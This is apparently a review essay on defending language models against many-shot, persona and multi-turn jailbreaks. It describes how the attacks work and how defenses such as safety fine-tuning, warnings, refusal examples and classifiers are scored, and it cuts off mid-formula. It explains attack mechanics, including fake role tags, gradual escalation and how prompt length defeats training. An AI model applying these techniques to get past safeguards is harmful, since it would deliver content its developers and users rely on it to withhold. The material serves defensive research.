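# Defenses against long-context, persona and multi-turn jailbreaks and their measured effect

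## Long prompts, personas and multi-turn conversations as jailbreaks, and how defenses are scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or a defamatory letter. Long-context attacks fill the prompt with examples, persona attacks give the model a character to play, and multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation. These three families are especially hard to defend against because they rely on features that ordinary customers want. Disabling long prompts, role-play and the memory of earlier messages would stop most of these attacks, but it would also remove much of what customers use the chatbot for.

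### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a large language model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model will continue any document it receives, including a threat. To turn it into a chatbot, they train it further, or "fine-tune" it, on conversations in which each message is labeled by sender. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five of these roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the business that builds an application on the model, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the output of programs that the model calls. Many other companies use a single system role for the standing instructions of whoever runs the application. OpenAI also ranks the roles. A developer's instruction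 overrides a user's, OpenAI's overrides a developer's, and text in an assistant message has no authority.

Developers add refusal inside this format. They pair harmful requests with replies that decline, and adjust the model's weights until such replies become likely. Usually they also have people or another model compare answers, and train the model toward the preferred ones. This training does not obviously delete what the model learned earlier about explosives or fraud. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that safety training suppresses harmful answers without ruling them out. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, attributes part of the problem to a weakness that earlier researchers identified, which is that training concentrates on the first few tokens of the reply. If a reply gets past its opening words without declining,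 much less of the training affects what comes next.

OpenAI's models learn to play only one participant in the conversation, the assistant. Developers who use a model through its programming interface can send it any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote.

### Why examples, characters and gradual conversations weaken refusal

A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt made up of invented dialogues, or "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. The attack became practical as models accepted longer prompts. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and some could take in a million a little over a year later. Anthropic tested prompts with up to 256 shots. Models still refused the real request after a handful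 of shots but complied after a very large number.

Anthropic attributes the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Performance on harmless tasks also improves with the number of examples along the same kind of curve, a power law. Anthropic also found that larger models often need fewer examples before they comply, which fits the explanation, since larger models tend to be better at learning from examples. Short versions of the attack are much less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues put twenty harmful question-and-answer pairs in front of 50 harmful requests and had another model score the replies. The attack worked on 44% of requests for Vicuna-7B, a small open model that already complied with 24% of them when asked plainly. It worked on 2% for Qwen3-8B and on none for Llama 2-7B.

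Persona jailbreaks assign the model a character likely to comply. They probably work because nearly all the refusals in the training data come from one speaker, the helpful assistant. When the prompt sets up a different speaker, the most natural continuation is whatever that character would say, and a character such as a gangster in a crime story does not usually refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then reworked with eleven known attack techniques, each in a single message. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across all attacks, and role-play and template attacks were one of the two categories with the highest average success.

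Characters are also a legitimate feature, which complicates the defense. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. But no message can lift the "root" rules, such as those against helping with serious violence. A defense against persona attacks has to enforce the root rules while letting the model stay in character.

In a multi-turn jailbreak, each message may look harmless alone, which leaves little for a filter that reads one message at a time to detect. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe how early turns set up an innocent context and draw the model into cooperating. The model's own replies then become part of the context for its next reply, and by the time the attacker states the request sharply, the model has already accepted much of the framing. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared six-turn dialogues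 with single adversarial prompts in the five harm categories where the single prompts did worst, and found increases in attack success of up to 44.8%. Short conversations can also succeed. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates from innocuous questions, against Llama 3.1 8B and collected 149 successes, which averaged just over three user messages each.

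These types of jailbreak overlap in practice. A multi-turn attacker may start by setting up a persona, and Anthropic found that combining many-shot prompts with other published jailbreaks shortened the prompt the attack needed.

### Where a defense can act

A developer can change the training data, the prompt, or the model's internal state, or add a separate classifier.

Training a model on examples of an attack adds no computation when the model runs, and the product looks the same to customers. But it changes the model's weights, with side effects that nobody can fully predict, and it may protect only against attacks that resemble the examples.

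Prompt-level defenses filter, rewrite or shorten a prompt, or add a warning to it, before the model sees it. Sheta and Masoudi mention two older ones, SmoothLLM and perplexity filtering. SmoothLLM makes random edits to a prompt and checks whether the model's behavior changes. Perplexity filtering rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Both suit attacks that use machine-generated gibberish. Persona and multi-turn attacks use ordinary prose, so there is much less reason to expect a perplexity filter to catch them.

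A model's internal state is the set of numbers it computes as it processes text. A defender can check these numbers for signs of danger or push them in a chosen direction (activation steering). GradSafe, the detector that Sheta and Masoudi studied, takes the first approach. It pairs the user's text with the opening of a compliant reply, computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely, and compares the direction of that change with one typical of harmful prompts. Methods like this need access to the weights, so a business that rents a model over the internet cannot apply them itself.

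A separate classifier works without changing the main model. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that labels prompts or replies against a list of harm categories. The designer has to choose which text the classifier receives. A classifier that receives only the user's messages can stop a conversation before the first harmful word appears, which matters when the model can also send emails or run code. But it has no access to the reply, where a gradual attack often first becomes recognizable. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the input that produced it, so it has that evidence, but it must run while the model is generating the reply.

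### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers score attacks and defenses by attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that most papers report this as the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that work, as the name suggests. A goal is one harmful request, and the attacker may have had many tries at it. In one comparison they examined, a method that scored 89% appeared to beat one that scored 31%, but the first could pick the best of 392 sampled replies per request and the second had only one.

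If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds in 2% of attempts therefore has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A developer and a critic could accurately report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same attack, depending on whether they count single attempts or sets of 100. A defense that cuts the per-attempt rate tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the 100-attempt figure to about 18%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has roughly an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

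Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Requests differ in difficulty, and if the 2% average comes from two requests in a hundred that always work and ninety-eight that never do, a hundred tries at each still yields 2%. For an attacker who only repeats the same requests, 87% is therefore an upper bound. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, but a company that suspends accounts after a run of flagged requests may stop the attacker early.

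Plain repetition is already quite effective against some models. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. A scoring model counted no successes with one try per request and 50% with 100 tries, though an informal reading by hand put the latter figure at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate from 50 tries at unmodified requests, on a Llama 2 model with the randomness of its output set high. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods reported 88% for the best one. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not exactly comparable. Even so, an elaborate attack that takes 50 tries should succeed more often than the plain request repeated 50 times.

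Somebody or something also has to decide that the model complied. This judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or, increasingly, another language model with written instructions. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to the same attacks on three small models, for 150 cases per attack:

| Attack | No refusal phrase in the reply | Classifier trained on human preferences | Language model scoring how specific and convincing the reply is |
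|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranks first when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, but it is nearly worthless when the reply must help with the request. The researchers read 50 of its replies from Vicuna and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Success rates for multi-turn attacks also depend on the scoring method. Zhang and colleagues found that Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 86.8% of goals against GPT-4o when scored by the attack's own judge, but on 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's success rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

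Judge errors also distort comparisons between defended and undefended models. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured failure rate equals the true rate times the judge's hit rate, plus the share of safe replies times its false-alarm rate. If two systems each fail on half of attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, the measured rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. When true failures are rare, most of the measured rate can come from false alarms. If a defense cuts true failures to 1% and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, the measured rate will be near 6%, and further improvement will barely change it. Maple and colleagues found that their own language-model judges leaned toward calling safe replies unsafe.

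Measured attack success also depends on the attack's budget and settings. The success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5 when Zhang and colleagues cut its limit from 50 exchanges with the model to 10. Most attacks also come in variants, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a gap of 18 to 33 percentage points between the best single variant's success rate and the combined coverage of all variants. A defender who tests against only one variant is therefore likely to underestimate the exposure.

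Tests also differ in whether the attacker knows about the defense. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to it. The MLCommons benchmark is static. Maple and colleagues collected known techniques for it, and they keep the exact prompts secret so that developers cannot train against them. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or revises the attack in response to the defense. Crescendo's users often call it adaptive because it adjusts to the model's replies, although it may not take any detector into account. In Sheta and Masoudi's experiment, the attack had no information about the detector, yet GradSafe, scoring one message at a time, separated successful Crescendo conversations from harmless ones no better than chance. Failing a static test is strong evidence against a defense, but passing one is only weak evidence that it works, so researchers retest published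 defenses with attacks built specifically to break them.

### What a defense costs ordinary users

The easiest way to score well on any of these tests is to refuse everything. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes, including that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the content is harmless. They recommend reading safety scores beside capability scores, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Stricter defenses usually increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

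A defense's measured error rate depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. Sheta and Masoudi first tested their detector on 183 synthetic conversations about subjects like cooking and travel, and it ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 98% of the time. On 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, that figure dropped to 76%. The alarm threshold they had set on the synthetic conversations also flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless conversations than attacks. If one conversation in ten thousand is an attack, a classifier that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will block about a hundred harmless conversations for each attack.

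Defenses also require more computation. GradSafe needs one backward pass, a type of calculation used in training, for every user message. A classifier requires running a second model, and a defense that tries several altered copies of a prompt multiplies the computation. A defense can also remove features. Anthropic noted that limiting prompt length would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaks entirely, but it looked for another way because its customers wanted long inputs.

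## Training models on many-shot attacks: two experiments that disagree

The most direct defense against many-shot jailbreaks is to add such prompts to the safety training, with a refusal as the correct final answer. Anthropic tried this in 2024 and concluded that it only increases the prompt length needed for the attack to succeed. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained a small open model on a different mix of attacks and found the weakness almost gone. Panickssery also co-authored the Anthropic paper, and the later study builds and scores test prompts the same way, so differences in measurement are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

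Anthropic mainly attacked Claude 2.0, a model it released in 2023. The model never gave a harmful answer when five invented exchanges preceded the harmful request, but it consistently did with 256. On requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated content, the rate of harmful answers was still climbing when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 exchanges were also enough to make other companies' models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the malevolent answers to yes-or-no questions testing for malevolent personality traits.

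### The power law

A count of refusals is a coarse measure. A model may refuse after 5 shots and again after 50, although the second prompt has brought it much closer to complying. Anthropic therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL). The researchers took a harmful reply they already had, calculated how probable the model found that exact reply after a given prompt, and took the negative logarithm of the probability. A reply with a probability of 1% has an NLL of about 4.6, one with a probability of 10% has about 2.3, and a certain reply has zero. As the number of shots n increased, the average NLL of the harmful replies fell along a curve:

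NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as the prompt gets longer. K is a floor that the NLL never drops below, however long the prompt. If K is zero, C is the NLL after one shot, and an attacker can halve the NLL by quadrupling the number of shots when α = 0.5, or by doubling it when α = 1. The curve also becomes a straight line when K is zero and both axes of the graph are logarithmic, which is why researchers call C the intercept and α the slope.

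An invented example shows why C and α are worth separating. Suppose a model has C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and starts complying when the NLL falls to 0.5, a probability of about 60%. The attack then needs (C / 0.5)^(1/α) shots, which is 64. Safety training that doubles C to 8 raises this to 256 shots, while training that leaves C at 4 and halves α to 0.25 raises it to 4,096. An attacker can cancel any increase in C by lengthening the prompt, but has to lengthen it more when α is smaller.

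A test with short prompts would rank these two defenses in the wrong order. After one shot, the original model gives the harmful reply with a probability of 1.8%. Doubling C cuts that to 0.03%, but an attacker needs only four times as many shots to offset this. Halving α does not change the probability after one shot.

An attacker may be able to use even 4,096 shots. At an average of 125 tokens per shot, the prompt would be about 512,000 tokens long, and some models accept a million. To stop the attack at every length, a developer would have to bring α close to zero or raise K above the level at which the model complies. In the example, raising K to 0.3 moves the failure from 64 shots to 400, and raising it to 0.5 prevents the failure.

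Anthropic had two reasons to think that the exponent α would be hard to reduce. It was larger in larger models, so attacks on them need fewer examples. Harmless in-context learning also follows a power law, and if the same mechanism produces both effects, training that weakens the attack could also make the model worse at learning from a customer's examples.

### What Anthropic's training changed

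The researchers first tracked the curve during ordinary safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good replies, and reinforcement learning, where a second model rewards the better of the model's own replies. Both methods raised the intercept, so a harmful reply became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither lowered the exponent. More of the same training would therefore force an attacker to use a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt would still work.

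They then trained directly on the attack. For the supervised version, they collected harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested it with prompts of up to 30. The intercept went up again, and the exponent hardly changed. The model was less likely to comply at every length they tested, but each added shot still increased compliance at about the same rate as before.

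As a control, the researchers also filled prompts with examples of good behavior and measured how likely a good reply was. After enough training, the slope of the curve relating the number of examples to that likelihood went to zero. More good examples made no difference because the model already gave good replies by default. Examples of bad behavior still influenced it, which suggests that the training had changed the model's starting point but not its ability to pick up a harmful pattern.

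For the reinforcement learning version, Anthropic used a snapshot of Claude Instant from before reinforcement learning (the later conference version of the paper calls it a smaller Claude 2.0 model). The researchers replaced the harmful requests in the usual training mix with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. When an attack worked, the reward model penalized the harmful reply. The intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same. The researchers also varied the share of attacks in the mix, up to half of all prompts, and the results were qualitatively similar.

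Changing the labels in the prompt did not weaken the attack either. Anthropic swapped the user and assistant labels in its fake dialogues, translated them into another language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope, and the attack seemed to get slightly stronger. This evidence suggests that blocking the standard labels would help a developer little, since an attacker can use other labels and a long enough prompt. Over many examples, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels became similar to those of the real ones.

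Anthropic acknowledged that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a short context window, but doubted that this would last, because adding another known jailbreak to the prompt lowers the intercept again. In the invented example, a second technique that halved C would undo the whole gain from training, and the model would again fail at 64 shots instead of 256. The researchers left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do better. The best result in their paper came from placing a warning around the prompt, which cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2% without changing the model's weights.

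Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied why each example has an effect in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They put increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt. After one example, the state was among those that harmful requests normally produce, and the model refused. After 16, it was among those that harmless requests produce. The states after 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in between, in order. They argue that reading the examples has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them for a few steps.

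The measured drift fits Anthropic's curves well. Safety training that raises the intercept would start the model further from the boundary, and training that lowers the exponent would shrink the effect of each example. The theory is less secure because it depends on an approximation that holds only for small changes. One of its two formulas also averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them, so that formula alone does not predict that more examples push the model further.

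### Real and fake role tags in the training data

Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that a model could learn to resist the pattern if it were trained on more varied attacks. They focused on role tags, which mark who sent each message. In the strongest form of the attack, the prompt contains the model's real tags, so the invented replies look like the model's own earlier messages. A company that hosts a model can strip these tags from user input, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes, such as an ordinary word in brackets.

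The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. The attacks in this training set contained between 8 and 65 shots. Half used the real tags, and half used fake tags that varied from prompt to prompt. In some of the invented dialogues, an assistant answered harmful questions, and in others it insulted a user who had asked something innocent. Every attack ended with a proper reply, either a refusal or a polite answer, and the researchers trained the model only on that last message. They added ordinary conversations to preserve the model's normal manner and a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve its in-context learning.

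The tests used prompts of up to 48 shots, with 100 attacks per question set. Two of the four sets, one of harmful questions and one of insults, came from the same collections as the training data but used different examples. The other two had harmful questions from sources not used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies at the maximum length, which was 28 shots for the second unseen set and 48 for the others. Where the judges differed, it gives both figures.

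| Question set | Untuned, real tags | Trained, real tags | Untuned, fake tags | Trained, fake tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, first unseen source | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, second unseen source | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults, source used in training | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

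Training almost eliminated the attack's effect on all four sets, including the two unseen ones. At the maximum length, the trained model did about as well as it did with no examples in the prompt. On harmful questions, stripping the tags worked just as well without any training. Training clearly improved on stripping only for the insults, where the untuned model still behaved badly in more than half of its replies, possibly because an innocent question contains nothing to trigger a refusal and the model's only defense is its habit of being polite. The insults also took hold with few examples. After four shots with real tags, 58% of the untuned model's replies were appropriate, compared with at least 93% on harmful questions.

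The NLL curves are a more sensitive measure. Stripping the tags flattened the untuned model's curve across the tested range. Fine-tuning flattened it further and often removed the slope. Combining the two worked best, flattening the curve and raising the NLL at every length. These results contradict Anthropic's finding that training left the slope almost unchanged. The raw NLL values are not comparable between the papers. Anthropic's run into the hundreds, presumably because they sum the NLL of every token in a reply, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery find that attacks start to succeed at an NLL of about 1.

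The pair tried other methods before settling on this one. They added vectors to the model's internal state to mark which text came from the user and which from the model. Each version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted the processing of normal prompts. Fine-tuning with the vectors never reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In another variant, they trained the model on the fake assistant messages inside the attack, expecting this to help it tell fake tags from real ones. This flattened the curves dramatically, and the model did well on the usual behavior checks. They still dropped it, because a model trained to predict harmful messages might also learn to write them.

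### What the training cost ordinary users

Ackerman and Panickssery sampled 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a public test of over-refusal. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and slightly more of the toxic ones. This is encouraging, because training on attacks could have made the model refuse more harmless requests. The ordinary conversations in the training set may have helped, and so may teaching the model to write specific refusals instead of a stock phrase.

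The test of in-context learning was a puzzle in which the model sees strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of the words "odd" and "even". The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to work it out from the examples. The model did equally well before and after training, with anything from 1 to 64 examples. This partly answers Anthropic's worry that a defense would damage the general ability to learn from examples. But the puzzle resembles the number sequences in the training data, so it may overstate how well that ability survived on other tasks.

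None of these checks covers the users this training is most likely to harm. A content moderator might paste in a hundred labeled abusive comments and ask the model to label the next one. A novelist might supply long dialogue in which a character behaves appallingly. These prompts resemble the attack much more than a puzzle about ones and zeros does, and a model trained to resist patterns of harmful text could plausibly mishandle them.

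Conversation quality showed a small loss. On MT-Bench, a standard test in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations, the trained model scored 7.73 and the original 7.85, a difference well within the noise. The judges were less indifferent when they saw two replies side by side and had to pick the more appropriate one. After long, harmless conversations, they preferred the untuned model:

| Situation | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the untuned model |
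|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions after a series of polite exchanges | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Real user conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 18–22% | 53% |
| Harmful questions from the first unseen source, after earlier refusals | 67–70% | 11–15% |

The researchers read the replies and concluded that the two models differed mostly in style. The original model explains more and often uses bulleted lists, which is typical of models trained on human preferences. The trained model had partly lost these habits. Style also made the trained model's refusals better, since they addressed the particular request, while the original model gave a curt, generic apology.

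Style may not be the whole explanation. When the judges rated each reply by itself, the share of appropriate replies on the Chatbot Arena conversations fell from 93% to 88% according to Claude, and from 78% to 69% according to GPT-4. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a considerable loss, as the confidence interval on GPT-4's ratings extends to a drop of 21 points. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training set would fix the problem. That is quite plausible, since a commercial developer would mix the attacks into far more training data, but they did not test it.

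### Why the results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to the fake tags, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This explains the trained model's resistance to attacks with stripped tags better than it explains Anthropic's failure. Anthropic trained and tested on standard many-shot attacks in that experiment, and the slope still persisted, so a lack of practice with unfamiliar labels should not have mattered much. The fake tags may have helped indirectly, by forcing the model to attend to the content of the dialogues instead of a particular format, but nobody has isolated that effect.

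The length of the training prompts explains the disagreement at least as well. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so much of its test range was longer than any training prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful questions and 65 of insults, and tested only up to 48. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to resist prompts of the lengths it has trained on, and Anthropic's suggests that the resistance does not carry over to longer ones. But length does not explain everything either. If Anthropic's model had learned to ignore the examples in prompts as short as those in training, its curve should have been flatter at those lengths, but a single exponent described the whole range.

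The models also differ. Llama-3.1-8B is small, and small models tend to learn less from examples in the prompt, so there was less for the training to suppress. Ackerman and Panickssery use size to explain another difference, which is that stripping tags worked in their experiments but did little in Anthropic's. They suspect that their model could not make sense of the unfamiliar tags, and that in larger models stripping would do less and training would matter more. Anthropic's finding that unfamiliar labels gradually come to resemble the real ones is consistent with this. It also implies that stripping could lose its effect beyond 48 shots, even in a small model.

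A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A developer would train copies of one large model with and without fake tags, and on short and long attacks, then test them all at several times the longest training length. If the slope stayed near zero at those lengths, Anthropic's pessimism would look like a product of its particular training set. If the slope returned, developers would have to train on attacks as long as the context window allows, which is expensive, and repeat the work whenever they extended the window.

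### Longer prompts and attackers who adapt

The evidence for the defense is weakest for long prompts. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a context window of 128,000 tokens, but Ackerman and Panickssery give it as 8,192 and treat 48 shots as roughly the most that fits. The smaller figure is the window of the model's predecessor, Llama 3, and they seem to have carried it over. Their tests therefore covered about 6% of the length the model accepts.

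The correction changes what the paper's forecast implies. For the harmful questions from the training source, the researchers estimated the NLL at which attacks begin to succeed and extrapolated the trained model's curve to that level, which it reached at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They described this as four times the length of the window and so out of an attacker's reach. In a window of 128,000 tokens, it takes up a quarter of the space. If the forecast is right, the plain attack can still jailbreak the trained model, with a prompt that any user of the full window could send.

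The forecast is rough because it extends a line fitted on up to 48 shots to more than five times that length and places the threshold between just two observations. The paper does give a reason to trust the line, which is that Anthropic saw no change of slope up to hundreds of shots on larger models. By the same reasoning, the untuned model starts to fail at around 4 shots and the trained one at around 256, so an attack on the trained model needs a prompt roughly sixty times longer. That is a large gain for a day's work on a small model. But a slope remains, at least on that question set, and Anthropic's criterion for a lasting fix was a slope near zero.

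Where training flattened the curve almost completely, the protection could last much longer. With α at 0.05, an attacker would need about a million times as many shots to halve the NLL, and no existing context window could hold such a prompt. How often training achieves a curve that flat is unclear, because 100 attacks per set over a short range of lengths cannot reliably distinguish a very small slope from a moderate one.

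Answer counts have a similar limit, since even if 98 of 100 replies are appropriate, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The researchers also had the model give only its most likely reply to each attack, so the results leave out anything an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly.

The attackers in this study also did not adapt to the trained model. The fake tags are a response to stripping, which makes that part of the test harder than a purely static one, but the model had seen the same kind of fake tags in training. The attackers did not try a format chosen because the trained model handled it badly, or combine the examples with a second jailbreak. Anthropic had already found that combining the examples with a known technique that pressures the model to open its reply agreeably raised the chance of a harmful answer at every prompt length.

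There is some reason to expect that an adaptive attacker would do better. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) made the defender's task as simple as possible by counting an output as unsafe only if it contains the word "purple". The researchers fine-tuned models to avoid the word, and after careful tuning of the training settings, the models did very well on prompts like those in the training data. The researchers then tested them with GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that breaks it. GCG had to run longer and use longer strings, but it still succeeded. It requires access to the weights, so customers of a hosted model could not run it directly. Anyone who downloads an open model like Llama can, and can also undo the safety training with further fine-tuning, as Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge.

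Outside researchers have trouble repeating this kind of training on the largest commercial models because the developers keep the weights private. Chen and colleagues compared their defense with MTSA and MUSE, two published methods that fine-tune on safety data. They could do this only on the two small open models in their study, not on the commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacking a hosted model from outside does not settle the question either, because the model may have filters whose effects outsiders cannot separate from those of its training. Anthropic announced in April 2024 that it had added mitigations to its own systems, after briefing other developers about the attack.

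## Warnings, filters and rewriting applied to long prompts

A developer can also change the prompt and leave the model's weights alone. In the best-known result of this kind, the success rate of one many-shot attack fell from 61% to 2%. Anthropic's April 2024 announcement credited methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", and press reports such as Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* repeated the description. In Anthropic's paper, however, the researchers report the same figures for the Cautionary Warning Defense, which places a warning around the prompt, and they describe no classifier.

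### What Anthropic measured

The first warning told Claude 2.0 that the coming question might try to trick it into acting against its values or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. The prompt then gave the invented dialogues, the harmful request, and a one-line reminder to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles."

Anthropic compared the warnings with In-Context Defense, a method from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). The defender puts examples of harmful questions and refusals before the user's prompt, which is meant to teach the model to refuse through in-context learning. The researchers chose 20 harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 pairs before every attack. Against a 205-shot prompt, In-Context Defense lowered attack success only from 61%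 to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks, down to 8 shots. More refusal examples might have helped, but the researchers thought a defense that has to grow with the attack was impractical.

It is unclear which requests the figures cover. The main text reports them for the deception category alone, but Appendix I describes 256 test questions from all the harm categories. If the figures are based on all 256 questions, 2% is about five successful attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. Either way, the result covers one model and one type of attack.

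The announcement and the paper may also describe different systems. Anthropic compared its methods to its work on elections, where it identifies certain queries and adds context to them. A product could similarly use a classifier to pick out suspicious prompts and add a warning only to those. Most customers would then never get the warning, but the classifier would miss some attacks. If it caught 90% of them and the warnings worked as well as in the paper, attack success would be about 8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61%).

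Anthropic did not measure how much the warnings reduced the model's usefulness to ordinary users. The researchers left that question to future work, and the announcement described it as still under study. The reduction could be considerable, because every customer's prompt would include text that encourages the model to refuse. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example from defending against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves. One defense added a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal the user's private information, which may be difficult to use in a product because some users want the model to share private data with people they trust.

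### Why the end of the prompt matters

The two defenses differ in content (instructions versus examples) and in position. The refusal examples came before 205 harmful dialogues, whereas the second warning came right before the model's reply. Anthropic did not test these differences separately, so its results do not show which difference mattered.

Chen and colleagues' defense, SafeEnd, adds one example of a harmful question and a refusal after the user's request. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also tried placing the example at the start of the prompt and in the middle of the attacker's dialogues. The table gives attack success rates for 32-shot attacks and for Crescendo, the automated multi-turn attack, on two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

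| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One refusal at the start of the prompt had about as little effect as Anthropic's 20 refusals, but the same refusal at the end nearly stopped the attack. This suggests that the closing reminder accounted for most of the Cautionary Warning Defense's effect, although only a test of each warning alone could confirm it.

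Chen and colleagues also measured some side effects that Anthropic did not report. With SafeEnd, Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On OKTest, a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Training Llama with MUSE instead raised its XSTest rate to 28%. SafeEnd barely changed scores on general knowledge, mathematics and long documents, including for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it added about 0.05 seconds of processing time to a 64-shot prompt.

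The paper's main results give Qwen's undefended many-shot rate as 39.5% at 32 shots, but its discussion of longer prompts gives 22.0% at 32 shots and 39.5% at 256. If 22.0% is correct, the gain at 32 shots is about half as large as the main results suggest. The defense also places a refusal after the user's question, which makes the last question in the prompt the defender's own and could confuse the model about which one to answer. The small loss on harmless tests is evidence that models still answer the right question, but the success rate of exactly zero for a strong multi-turn attack should be independently replicated.

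### How filters and rewriting work

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates input guards, which block a prompt, from input modification, which changes the prompt and lets the model answer. If a guard blocks a prompt by mistake, the customer gets no answer, while a bad modification usually makes the answer worse.

The simplest modification is a reminder in the system prompt to follow the safety rules. In a many-shot attack, this reminder is far from the model's reply, with all the harmful dialogues in between.

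A perplexity filter is a guard. Its score for a prompt, computed with a language model, is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(token given the tokens before it))

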